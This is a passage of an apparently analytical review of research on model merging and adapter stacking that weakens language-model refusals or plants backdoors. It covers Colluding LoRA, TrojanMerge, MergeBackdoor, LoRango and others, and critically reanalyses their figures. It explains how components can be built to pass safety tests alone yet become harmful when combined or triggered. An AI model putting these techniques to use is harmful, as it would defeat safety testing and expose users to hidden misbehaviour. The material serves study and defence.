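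Ding infers that the effect would survive small changes in strength and some weighted merges, because the region of low compliance loss around the pair is continuous. That seems right for strengths close to 1. A plain average of the two adapted models is a larger change, since it puts each adapter at half strength, and the steep part of the loss surface lies near the full-strength pair. The main test measured harmful response rates only at full strength, so its results don't show how an average would behave.

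### TrojanMerge

Li and colleagues worked with whole models, which people more often average than stack. From each of three families, they took the pretrained model, a chat model and a second instruction-tuned model, which was Tulu 2 7B for Llama 2, Tulu 3 8B for Llama 3 and OpenChat 3.5 for Mistral. They altered the chat model and the second instruction-tuned model, merged the two, and tested every version on the 520 AdvBench requests.

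| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate, chat model, before → after alteration | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Harmful response rate, second model, before → after | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| Harmful response rate, merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Harmful response rate, merge of the altered models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
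| MMLU score, chat model, before → after | 46.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 57.1 | 64.1 → 48.1 |
| MMLU score, second model, before → after | 51.7 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 59.7 | 64.1 → 49.7 |

These merges used task arithmetic. Li and colleagues define the rate as the share of harmful outputs but do not name the judge, so the figures are best compared with each other and not with those for Colluding LoRA.

The table does not support describing the altered models as individually benign. Of the four Llama models, only the second Llama 3 model stayed close to its original rate. The Mistral rates barely changed, but the original Mistral model already answered a quarter of AdvBench's blunt requests, so the altered versions are poor examples of safe components.

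Tests of general ability also reveal the alteration. Every altered model lost at least five points on MMLU, and the Mistral models lost 16.0 and 14.4, although Li and colleagues call the losses minimal. Guessing earns 25 on this four-option exam, so the drop from 64.1 to 48.1 removed about two fifths of what the model scored above chance. Perplexity rose for all six models. Anyone who ran both a safety test and an ability test on each upload and compared the results with the original model's would have found at least one change in every case.

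The second model in the Llama 3 family is therefore the closest to a clean component. Its safety score barely changed, but its ability score fell by 5.3 points. Ding's adapters were cleaner, showing no comparable change in either kind of test.

### How much of the harm is due to the merge

Since some of the altered Llama models were already harmful alone, part of the merged model's rate may be inherited. The interaction measure gives a way to estimate how much, with the merge of the originals standing in for the base model. For Llama 2, adding the two separate increases to that merge's rate gives

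1.9 + (26.3 − 3.1) + (29.0 − 8.1) = 46.0%

The measured rate was 71.9%, about 26 points more than simple addition explains. The same gap is about 54 points for Llama 3 and 59 for Mistral.

This is only approximate, mainly because the separate increases come from unmerged models. The proper comparison would merge each altered model with the original version of the other, but Li and colleagues report neither merge. An alteration that adds 23 points to a chat model might add more or less once that model is merged with an unaltered one. An equal average halves the strength of each alteration. Halving the two increases lowers the prediction for Llama 2 from 46% to 24%, so the full-strength sum may well overstate how much of the result the additive explanation can account for.

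The prediction also depends on the scale on which the two effects add. If they add in log-odds at full strength, the prediction is 50% for Llama 2 and 61% for Llama 3. Much of the rise in those families could then come from combining two models that had each lost some of the same safeguard. For Mistral, the log-odds prediction is still only about 27%, compared with 85.4% measured.

A cruder argument requires no scale. The two altered Llama 2 models answered 26.3% and 29.0% of the test requests harmfully, so together they covered at most 55.3%, assuming no overlap. The merged model answered 71.9% harmfully. It therefore gave harmful answers to at least 16.6% of the requests, about 86 of the 520, that neither component had answered harmfully. Any overlap between the components would raise this minimum.

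| Family | Additive prediction, full effects | Additive prediction, half effects | Measured | Harmful in the merge only, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 46.0% | 24.0% | 71.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3 | 26.6% | 14.9% | 81.0% | 54.6% |
| Mistral | 26.4% | 25.2% | 85.4% | 36.1% |

The last column is the preprint's strongest evidence for harm that appears only in combination. It still depends on the judge, and a component that did not answer harmfully may have written something muddled instead of refusing. But judging errors would have to be very common to account for more than half of the requests in the Llama 3 family. If the components did refuse those requests, the refusal margin cannot be linear in the weights.

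### Merge strength, balance and method

Li and colleagues found that the effect depends on the merging strength λ, which scales the combined weight change. At λ = 1 the merged model is a weighted average of the two altered models, and at λ = 0 it is the pretrained model. The harmful response rate was low at λ = 0.4 and below (about 20% for Llama 3), rose sharply around 0.6, and peaked at 1.0.

Here λ scales the safety training as well as the alterations, so a merge at λ = 0.4 has 40% of the alterations but only about 40% of the training that taught the models to follow instructions and refuse. Such a model might score low because it seldom gives a coherent answer, so a low score doesn't show that a low λ is safe. To distinguish safety from incoherence, an experimenter would need to measure the unaltered merge's score and general ability at each λ. Li and colleagues give one rate per family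 for the unaltered merge.

The mixing ratio also mattered. For Mistral, a 60:40 mix reached 84.8%, almost the same as the main result. A 90:10 mix reached only 46.9%, but that was still far above the 23.1% and 26.2% of the two altered models on their own.

Changing the merging method helped only a little. Besides task arithmetic, Li and colleagues tried DARE, TIES and KnOTS, which expresses the components' weight changes in shared coordinates before merging them. Average rates across the three families ranged from 73.6% for KnOTS to 79.4% for task arithmetic. The lowest result was 60.6%, for Llama 2 with KnOTS, and the highest was 88.1%, for Llama 3 with TIES.

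Settings within a method made more difference. When DARE dropped 80% of each model's weight changes, the merged Llama 3 model's rate fell to 14.2%, below the 23.3% of its altered chat model alone. Yu and colleagues had found that models keep most of their performance after losing 90% of the changes from fine-tuning, so the harmful effect in Llama 3 was apparently more fragile than ordinary skills. The merged Mistral model, however, stayed above 63% at every dropping rate tested. When TIES kept only the largest 10% of changes, Llama 3's rate was still 56.0%.

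Where Li and colleagues do not specify the merge settings, they searched for the combination that produced the most harm. The headline rates are therefore close to the worst a user could get from these models, not what a typical user would get. The gap may be modest for task arithmetic, because harm peaks at full strength with roughly equal shares, which is a plain average. For DARE it could be large, as the Llama 3 result indicates.

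### Existence and frequency

One genuine counterexample is enough to show that testing each component separately does not justify trusting the combination. Colluding LoRA provides a good one, which held up under two judges, on three models and with a set of requests not used to make the adapters. TrojanMerge provides less clear evidence, but the requests that only the merged models answered are hard to dismiss.

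Neither experiment shows how often ordinary components lose refusals when combined, because the researchers in both searched for weights that would produce this failure. Someone training a real mathematics adapter does not do that. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of components that people published for other purposes.

The control merges in both preprints did not collapse, and *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports near-zero AdvBench rates for all ten pairwise merges of five ordinary fine-tuned models. These results are mild evidence that merging uncommonly removes refusals by accident. Even ten independent merges without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%, and these ten are not independent because they reuse the same five models.

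Heavy use of AdvBench limits both results. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found considerably more near-duplicate requests in AdvBench and HarmBench than in same-sized samples of a school mathematics dataset. It also found an excess of overtly alarming words that a real adversary would avoid. Because of the near-duplicates, AdvBench's 520 requests provide less information than 520 distinct ones would. The alarming wording strengthens the finding about the pair, since a combination that complies with such plainly worded requests has surely lost its refusals, but it also makes the requests an easy test of whether each component still refuses on its own.

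All the models in these experiments have eight billion weights or fewer, and it is not known whether much larger models would lose their refusals in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tunes combine more linearly after more pretraining. This gives some reason to expect fewer accidental interactions in models that train for longer, but little reason to expect fewer interactions between components built to produce them.

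No independent replication of either experiment seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up to Colluding LoRA is *LoRango* (2026), in which a different team applied the same principle to image generators and got a similar result. It tested different models and a different kind of harm, so the language-model figures are still supported only by the two original preprints.

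## Experiments that build components to hide a backdoor or an image substitution

A combination that no longer refuses harmful requests is fairly easy to catch because it fails ordinary safety tests. Researchers have also built combinations that misbehave more selectively. Some work normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. In another experiment, two adapters for an image generator change what the picture shows only when a user loads them as a matching pair.

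### Backdoors that need both a merge and a trigger

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, made models that contain no working backdoor until someone merges them. They called the technique MergeBackdoor and tested it on ViT, an image classifier, on BERT, a text classifier, and on two language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets, on subjects such as handwritten digits, traffic signs, film reviews and news articles. In a typical test, they merged two classifiers trained for different tasks, such as one for digits and one for photographs of animals and vehicles.

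The harm in these experiments is that the merged model mislabels inputs containing the trigger, giving them the label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get this label. It was no better than random guessing in the separate models but reached nearly 100% in the merged models.

Wang and colleagues also tried the MergeBackdoor trigger on the separate models and found no backdoor behavior in either. The same test would have exposed an ordinary backdoor, which stays hidden only from testers who don't know the trigger.

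The success rate of random guessing depends on the number of labels. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model unaffected by the trigger will still give the attacker's label to about half of the reviews. With ten digits, the rate is about 10%. If the merged model always gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present, the interaction is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50, or 50 percentage points, for the reviews and 90 for the digits, even though the backdoor works equally well in both.

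A MergeBackdoor model makes the forced mistake only if both components and the trigger are present. Testing the finished combination is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough, since the tester will rarely know which trigger to try. In Colluding LoRA, by contrast, any AdvBench test of the pair would have revealed the loss of refusals.

Wang and colleagues report that the models classified clean inputs about as well as normally trained models, both before and after merging, so ordinary accuracy tests would not expose them either. The altered models in TrojanMerge, however, had lost some general ability.

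The backdoor worked with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merging. Its success rate stayed high when Wang and colleagues merged in more models. It also stayed high when they changed the merge strength or each component's share, in every setting where the merged model still did its normal tasks well. A user probably could not have diluted the backdoor without making the merged model worse at those tasks.

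### One tampered model and an ordinary partner

MergeBackdoor requires the attacker to control every component in the backdoor, and the victim to choose those components together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, doubted that this would often happen in practice. They tampered with just one language model and merged it with one or two ordinary models, including some tuned for coding or for use in several languages. They noted that earlier attacks on merging had mostly forced a wrong label or a fixed output. Their attack instead makes the merged model answer, rather than refuse, harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase.

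The experiments used three model families and 120 requests from AdvBench. The ranges in the table cover three merging methods (task arithmetic, TIES and DARE), each tested with one partner and with two. The control merges use the unaltered model in place of the tampered one.

| Harmful response rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model alone, with or without the trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
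| Merge with the tampered model, trigger present | 90.8–94.2% | 85.8–89.2% | 93.3–95.8% |
| Merge with the tampered model, no trigger | 8.3–17.5% | 2.5–4.2% | 0% |
| Control merge, trigger present | 3.3–6.7% | 0–3.3% | 0% |
| Control merge, no trigger | 2.5% | 0–4.2% | 0% |

These results meet the definition of harm that appears only in combination. No component complied with more than 10% of the requests, with or without the trigger, and the tampered one complied with none. But every merge that included the tampered component complied with more than 85% of triggered requests. Zero compliance in 120 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, which is still far below 85%.

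The Llama merges behaved somewhat abnormally even without the trigger. In the worst case, the merged model answered 21 of the 120 plain requests (17.5%) harmfully, compared with three for the control. A developer who tested the merged model against a control could have noticed this without knowing the trigger, but the Qwen merges showed no such sign.

Chen and colleagues identified harmful answers by searching for keywords, a method that Mazeika and colleagues had found unreliable. A keyword search can count a muddled answer as harmful, so the rates above 85% may overstate how often the merged models gave useful help. But the same search flagged few answers from the control merges, so something in the tampered model clearly changed the behavior.

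The experiment also shows that harm can depend on combining two parts that were not made for each other. The partners were ordinary models that a developer might well choose, and the attacker is assumed not to know which ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backdoor should work with any model derived from the same original, but this is an extrapolation because they tested two partners in each family.

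They also proved a limit on how far such a model can be from the edge of the set of weights at which the model refuses a triggered harmful request. If merging moves the tampered model's weights by at most a distance ρ and takes them out of this set, then they must have started within ρ of its edge, because a straight path from a point inside the set to a point outside has to cross the edge.

Chen and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model in such a fragile position. The theorem does not establish this, because it gives a distance but not how many models lie within it. If a typical merge moves the weights a long way, ρ is large and many ordinary models could lie within that distance. Their 18 control merges are better evidence because none exceeded 6.7%, but these merges used only three original models and six partners.

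### Image adapters that respond to a matching partner

*LoRango* applies the same principle as Colluding LoRA to image generators, and neither needs a trigger in the input. People often load several adapters into a generator at once, perhaps one for a character and another for a painting style. The experimenters made pairs of adapters that each perform an advertised function. Loading both triggers the generator to produce something the user did not ask for, even when the prompt is ordinary.

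The experimenters tested four kinds of substitution: replacing the subject of the picture, replacing its overall style, changing the material or surface of objects, and disrupting the structure of the scene. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that can interpret images, to judge whether each substitution had taken place.

In the main test, with 3,000 images for each condition, matched pairs succeeded in 97.9% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on the larger SDXL. With only one of the tampered adapters loaded, the rates were 3.8% and 4.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 2.8% and 3.4% on SDXL. Untampered adapters had a rate of 0.0% on both. For SDXL the interaction is

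98.7 − 2.8 − 3.4 + 0.0 = 92.5 percentage points

and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is 89.5. Almost none of the effect therefore comes from adding up what the adapters do separately.

However, the tampered adapters sometimes made the substitution even when used alone, at rates of 2.8% (84 of 3,000 images) and 4.6% (138 of 3,000), while the untampered adapters never did. A tester who made 100 images with one tampered adapter should expect three to five substitutions, but might well dismiss them as ordinary errors because image generators often misread prompts.

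*LoRango* attributes the effect to layers that multiply two of their own internal signals. It applies the interaction measure's four-way subtraction inside the network and shows that the result would be zero if those layers were linear. The pair is thus a working example of the product of two weights.

#### Mismatched pairs

The most informative control combined an adapter from one pair with an adapter from another. If any two tampered adapters could disturb the generator, these mismatched combinations would produce unwanted substitutions too. In a set of four pairs, the experimenters made 1,200 images with mismatched adapters and found six unwanted substitutions, or 0.50%. Five of the six involved the same adapter. In a set of eight pairs, they found none in 5,600 images.

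Eight pairs gave the better result, but the adapters in that set, when loaded alone, changed the picture about twice as much as those in the four-pair set. The comparison was with the picture an untampered version would have produced from the same prompt and starting noise. The changes were still small, but the experimenters chose the four-pair set as their main configuration because its adapters changed the picture less.

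This selectivity makes the problem harder to find by trial and error. Taking one adapter from each side of the eight-pair set gives 64 possible combinations, and only the eight matched ones produce the substitution. A tester who tried a few combinations would probably see nothing wrong and might conclude that the adapters were safe to mix.

#### Other adapters and other models

People who combine image adapters often load more than two, so it matters whether the effect persists when others are present. With four unrelated adapters added to a matched pair, the success rate ranged from 87% to 99%, depending on the substitution. The same adapters also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a model compatible with SDXL. Success rates there ranged from 95% to 100%, although three of the four substitutions changed the picture less than they had on SDXL.

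The results for newer architectures are much less certain. The reported success rates are 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX, but each is based on only 20 images. The FLUX result, 16 successes in 20, is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. These tests show that the effect can occur in other architectures, but only roughly how often. They also do not show that an adapter made for one architecture would work on another.

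Most of the substitutions would be more annoying than dangerous. The test closest to the usual concerns of AI safety covered six categories of unsafe imagery, including violence, gore and self-harm, with 1,000 images for each combination of category and kind of substitution. Matched pairs reached a success rate of at least 80% in 17 of the 24 cases. However, the single-adapter rates of 2.8% to 4.6% come from the main test, and an adapter used alone could do better or worse in these categories, so the evidence is weaker for unsafe images than for substitutions in general.

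### Two halves of a single adapter

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack that splits a harmful change between the two factor matrices of one adapter. The attack targets systems where many participants train a shared model, and it relies on the server checking each matrix but never their product. A single factor matrix is not a usable adapter, so the attack does not show that two components can each pass a test of behavior and still be harmful together.

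### Backdoors that one component already carries

Most research on attacking merged models asks whether a backdoor in one component survives the merge. MergeBackdoor, by Wang and colleagues, instead builds components whose backdoor works only after they are merged. The two are easy to confuse because a component with an ordinary backdoor also passes a standard safety test, which doesn't include the trigger. If the merged model is then tested with the trigger, the harmful behavior could be due to the merge or just the trigger. To find out whether the merge matters, the tester also has to try the trigger on the component alone.

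Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that older backdoors for image classifiers worked nearly 100% of the time in their own model but less than 20% of the time after merging. Merging usually scales down each component's changes, which weakens the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues then built a backdoor that still worked more than 90% of the time after merging, with only one tampered model in the merge. This showed that one contributor can compromise the merged model, but the tampered model already contains the complete backdoor before the merge.

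In one version of BadMerging, the harmful behavior depends less on combining models than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues describe a tampered model, tuned to recognize everyday objects, that makes a merged model mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. Someone else supplied the component for traffic signs, so the mistake seems to require both. But the models belong to the CLIP family and can sort images into any list of named classes, so a tester with the trigger could give the tampered model the names of traffic signs and look for the same mistake without merging anything.

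Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, tested whether an attacker could do this with less compute by tuning the tampered image model with LoRA. In one of their comparisons, the success rate of the BadMerging attack fell from 98.6% to 57.3% when they switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA. Their own LoRA attack succeeded about 95–100% of the time under three common merging methods, and 71–90% under AdaMerging, which learns how much of each component to include. The tampered model again held the entire backdoor, and the attack still worked after a merge with five clean models, so small weight changes can carry a backdoor that survives merging.

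*Merge Hijacking* (2025) extended this line of work to language models. The attacker publishes one malicious model, and merging it with clean models produces a model that inherits the backdoor but still performs its normal tasks. Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to remove refusals. In the Llama family, their backdoor did not depend on merging. The trigger worked on 48.3% of requests in the malicious model alone and on 46.7% or less after merging, so a tester with the trigger would have found the harm before the merge.

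LoRATK belongs in the same group. Dong and colleagues describe it as an adapter backdoor that treats each adapter as an indivisible unit, so it extends the threat from whole models to the small files that people share. Because the backdoor is already in a single adapter and not divided among several, LoRATK is not evidence that safe components become harmful together.

*RogueMerge* (2026) covers the widest range of attacks, with more than 170 merged language models and six merging algorithms. Besides backdoors, it includes jailbreaking, which uses crafted text to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse; prompt injection, which uses such text to get a model to follow an outsider's instructions; and extraction of the hidden instructions that an operator has given the model. *RogueMerge* reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones across this range, so the problem of malicious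 components extends beyond backdoors. However, an attack's success after merging does not show whether the component was harmless before merging.

### Comparing the studies

The table lists the combination-only experiments first, then two of the attacks in which one component carries the whole backdoor. The rates measure different kinds of harm, so comparing them across rows doesn't show which attack is worse. For example, a 98% rate of changed pictures is not worse than a 60% rate of answers to dangerous requests. The useful comparison is within each row, between the components alone and the combination.

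| Study | Type of model | What activates the harm | Result alone | Result combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (Colluding LoRA) | Language models | Loading both adapters | 0.9–10.5% harmful answers on HarmBench | 47.8–68.6% |
| Li and colleagues (TrojanMerge) | Language models | Merging the two altered models | 3.1–29.0% harmful answers on AdvBench | 71.9–85.4% |
| Wang and colleagues (MergeBackdoor) | Image classifiers, text classifiers and language models | Merging, plus a trigger in the input | Random guessing, even with the trigger | Nearly 100% |
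| Chen and colleagues | Language models | Merging with an ordinary model, plus a trigger in the input | 0% for the tampered model, even with the trigger | 85.8–95.8% |
| *LoRango* | Image generators | Loading the matching partner | 2.8–4.6% | 97.9–98.7% |
| Dong and colleagues (Gradient Assembly Poisoning) | Language models trained by many participants | Multiplying the two factors of one adapter | A single factor is not a usable adapter | Similarity to reference text (BLEU score) fell from 0.83 to 0.71 in one model |
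| Zhang and colleagues (BadMerging) | Image classifiers | A trigger in the input | One model already has the backdoor | Over 90% |
| Yin and colleagues (LoBAM) | Image classifiers | A trigger in the input | One model already has the backdoor | 71–100% |

The rates for Colluding LoRA are those from the HarmBench classifier.

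## Experiments that combine components nobody tampered with

In every collapse of refusals described so far, a researcher had altered weights to cause it. Most people who merge models combine parts whose publishers meant no harm, such as a coding model and a mathematics model. Whether refusals survive such a merge seems to depend largely on which models had safety training. Refusals have mostly survived when the base model or both parents had it, but merging can weaken them considerably when only one parent did.

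### Merges of safe parents

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* tested ordinary updates to models that already refuse harmful requests. The experimenters used six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They then merged each model's five tuned versions in all ten possible pairs and gave the 60 merged models plain AdvBench requests.

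The harmful response rate, averaged over the ten pairs, was 0.0 for both Llama 2 models, 0.01 for Llama 3, 0.03 for Qwen, and 0.04 for DeepSeek and Gemma. The preprint gives no unit. The rates are low whether they are fractions or percentages, but they are probably fractions, so that 0.04 means 4%. Ten merges that each answer 520 requests produce 5,200 answers, and a single harmful answer would be about 0.02%, so 0.01 is too small to be a percentage. The preprint's main table lists 0.0% for all six models without an attack, which is hard to reconcile with 4% unless the experimenters used different requests there.

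However, an average can hide a bad pair. Ten merges could average 4% because each has a rate of around 4%, or because nine have a rate of 0% and one has a rate of 40%. The Llama 2 averages rule out such an outlier, but those for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma do not.

The tuned models also had rates near zero before merging, so the experiment tests whether losses of refusal margin that are individually too small to notice add up to a visible one. In these merges they did not. But training was only a single pass through each dataset at a low learning rate, and AdvBench is the easier set of requests. One of the programming datasets was CodeAlpaca, which Ding also used for the coding adapter that weakened Llama 3's refusals on HarmBench. The tuned models in the ten-pair study may really have been safer because the two teams trained differently, or they may have had damage that AdvBench missed and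 HarmBench would have revealed.

#### Merged models under attack

The same experimenters also tested the models on requests that each ended with an adversarial suffix, a string of text meant to make a model comply. The merged models gave harmful answers far more often than the tuned models they came from.

| Original chat model | Tuned models, average of five | Merged pairs, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
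| Llama 2 7B | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 42.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.8% | 74.8% |

Ordinary merged models were roughly twice as vulnerable to the suffix as single tuned models, but part or all of that gap could come from how the suffix was made. The experimenters had developed it on other merged models, so it probably suited merged targets better than single ones. A fair comparison would develop a second suffix on single tuned models and try both suffixes on both kinds of target.

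The preprint gives two explanations for the gap that are hard to reconcile. The main text attributes the weakness to the pretrained model that all the merges share, while an appendix attributes it mainly to merging. If the shared model were the whole explanation, the tuned models should have been about as vulnerable as the merges. If merging is responsible, then ordinary models lost some of their resistance when combined, though only against a hostile prompt.

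#### Parents with their own safety training

In TrojanMerge's control merges, the parents' common ancestor never learned to refuse, so an equal average halves the weight changes from each parent's safety training. If those changes point in similar directions, though, the two halves can add up to close to a full safeguard.

Li and colleagues found roughly that. The Llama 2 merge, at 1.9%, was safer than either parent, while the Mistral merge, at 24.0%, fell between its two parents, neither of which was very safe.

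Llama 3 is the only family in this control whose merged model gave more harmful answers than either parent, with 16 on the 520 AdvBench requests compared with 5 and 10. Chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 10, and the difference between 16 and 5 is borderline. Still, the parents together gave harmful answers to at most 15 requests, so the merged model must have given a harmful answer to at least one request that neither parent did. A slight difference in the answer's wording, or an error by the judge, could change how a single request is counted.

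The merged models also kept their general ability, so incoherent answers do not explain their low rates. Both Llama merges scored between their parents on MMLU, and the Mistral merge lost only about three points.

### Ordinary adapters on a model that refuses

As a control, Ding merged the ordinary coding adapter with each tampered adapter separately to check whether a tampered adapter removes refusals with any partner or only with its match. Neither merge came near the matched pair's rate, so the collapse in refusals depends on the match.

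The control merges also show how ordinary damage combines with a partner that makes a model safer. The base model's rate was 5.6%. The coding adapter alone raised it to 16.0%, while the tampered style and mathematics adapters alone lowered it to 0.9% and 1.6%, so each tampered adapter can roughly substitute for a safety adapter here. The table compares the measured rates with predictions made by adding the separate effects, first as rates and then in log-odds.

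| Llama 3 8B with | Sum of rates | Sum in log-odds | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and style | 11.3% | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| Coding and mathematics | 12.0% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

The mathematics adapter repaired the damage about as well as the log-odds sum predicts. The style adapter looked slightly safer on its own but repaired none of it, so a developer choosing by their separate rates would have picked the wrong one. Even if the style adapter's true rate were 2.5% instead of 0.9%, the log-odds prediction would be about 8%, half of what Ding measured.

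The repair did not make the model refuse indiscriminately. With the coding and mathematics adapters loaded, it refused only 1.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for the base model. It also predicted ordinary text slightly better than the base model did.

Each of these pairs contains a tampered adapter, and Ding reports no pair of two ordinary ones. A direct test would measure the coding adapter and an ordinary mathematics adapter separately and then stacked. Since the coding adapter alone reduced the refusal margin, adding a second one like it could plausibly weaken refusal substantially without any unusual interaction between them.

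#### Training in sequence

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come close to testing a combination of untampered components in *SafeAnchor*. They trained LoRA updates on a chat model in sequence, first for medicine, then law, then code. Without protection for the safeguards, a composite safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral 7B Instruct. General ability, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points in both models.

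The final model contains the original weights plus three changes, like a stack of three adapters, except that each change after the first starts from a model the earlier ones have already altered. The law update was never a separate part that someone could load on the original chat model and test, so the fall in safety isn't evidence that three parts were safe alone and harmful together. But it does show that ordinary domain training can damage safety far more than the gentle tuning in the ten-pair study did.

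The composite score also makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from refusals. It averages the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench requests, a truthfulness score and a bias score. A 47.8-point fall in the average means the three scores fell by about 143 points in total. The refusal rate can account for at most 100 of these, so truthfulness and bias must have worsened by at least 43 points combined.

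Guo and colleagues also tried O-LoRA, a method that trains each domain's update in a subspace orthogonal to the earlier ones. It scored 48.7, only about five points better than unprotected training. The product of two weights showed that, in theory, orthogonal updates can still do harm together. In this experiment, orthogonality also did little to preserve a safeguard that none of the updates was trained to protect.

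### Dilution when only one parent refuses

Averaging works differently when one parent has safety training and the other lacks it. Suppose that a chat model and a mathematics model come from the same pretrained model, θ₀. A merge that gives the chat model a share λ is

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ·τ(chat) + (1 − λ)·τ(math)

The safety training is part of τ(chat), so the merge scales it by λ, and nothing in τ(math) makes up for the loss. This weakening is dilution, and it requires no interaction between the parents. Suppose, for example, that the pretrained model has a refusal margin of −3, safety training adds 6, and mathematics training adds nothing. The merged model's margin is −3 + 6λ, so it refuses 95% of harmful requests at λ = 1, 77% at λ = 0.7, 50% at λ = 0.5 and only 8% at λ = 0.1.

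Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, measured something close to this while studying whether watermarks survive merging. They merged Llama 2 7B Chat with WizardMath 7B, a mathematics model derived from the same pretrained model, and tested the models on 50 forbidden questions and 50 school mathematics problems. The chat model refused 78% of the questions and solved 18% of the problems. WizardMath refused 22% and solved 52%, and the pretrained model refused 4% and solved 4%. The table compares merging by task arithmetic with merging by a combination of DARE and TIES.

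| Share of chat model | Refusals, task arithmetic | Problems solved, task arithmetic | Refusals, DARE and TIES | Problems solved, DARE and TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 46% | 72% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 50% | 78% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 44% | 78% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 36% | 82% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 28% | 84% | 46% |

With task arithmetic, refusals followed a curve much like the one in the illustration. An equal mix kept most of WizardMath's ability but lost about a quarter of the chat model's refusals. Someone tuning the mix only for mathematics would have chosen a share of 0.2 or 0.3, where the merged model refused at most 30% of forbidden questions.

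Combining DARE and TIES preserved nearly all refusals, even when the chat model's share was only 0.1. When Cong and colleagues tested the two methods separately, DARE with task arithmetic lost refusals as task arithmetic alone did, while TIES without DARE still refused at least 54% of the questions. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from TIES, probably because TIES keeps a change at full size when only the chat model's change survives trimming, whereas task arithmetic would shrink it to a tenth.

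That does not make TIES a safety measure, because it preserves strong changes of any kind, and the most harmful merge in TrojanMerge used it.

With only 50 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to seven points, so the 12% refusal rate at a share of 0.1 may not really be lower than WizardMath's 22%. Cong and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword search, which is unreliable. Neither problem would explain a steady rise from 12% to 78%.

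Dilution differs from harm that appears only in combination, because testing WizardMath alone would have revealed its weak refusals. It can still surprise a developer who assumes a mathematics model is harmless and tests only the chat model.

### Merging a chat model back toward its pretrained version

Some developers deliberately dilute safety training while trying to change something else. Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident, so they assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) reduced this problem by merging instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions. The merged model was often also more accurate than either parent. A halfway merge of Gemma 3 12B scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained version and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned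 one.

The merges of two models were tested on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, and on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A higher ToxiGen score indicates a safer model, while a higher WMDP score indicates more knowledge of dangerous subjects.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen 2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen 2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
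| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The hazardous-knowledge scores changed little, but ToxiGen scores fell sharply at the first step. Replacing a tenth of the instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version removed about two thirds of Gemma's ToxiGen gain from instruction tuning and all of Qwen's. Over the same step, Gemma lost less than one point each on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on difficult mathematics problems, so a developer who monitored only those abilities would have missed the ToxiGen decline.

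The meaning of the fall in ToxiGen scores is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe the test as a measure of generated toxicity, but ToxiGen was developed to train and test systems that detect hate speech. The pretrained Gemma and its first three merges all score exactly 43.2, which suggests that they give every item the same label. If so, these merges have become worse at recognizing hateful statements, but not necessarily more likely to produce them.

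#### The pretrained model as a safety floor

Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model. They conclude that the merge adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pretrained model.

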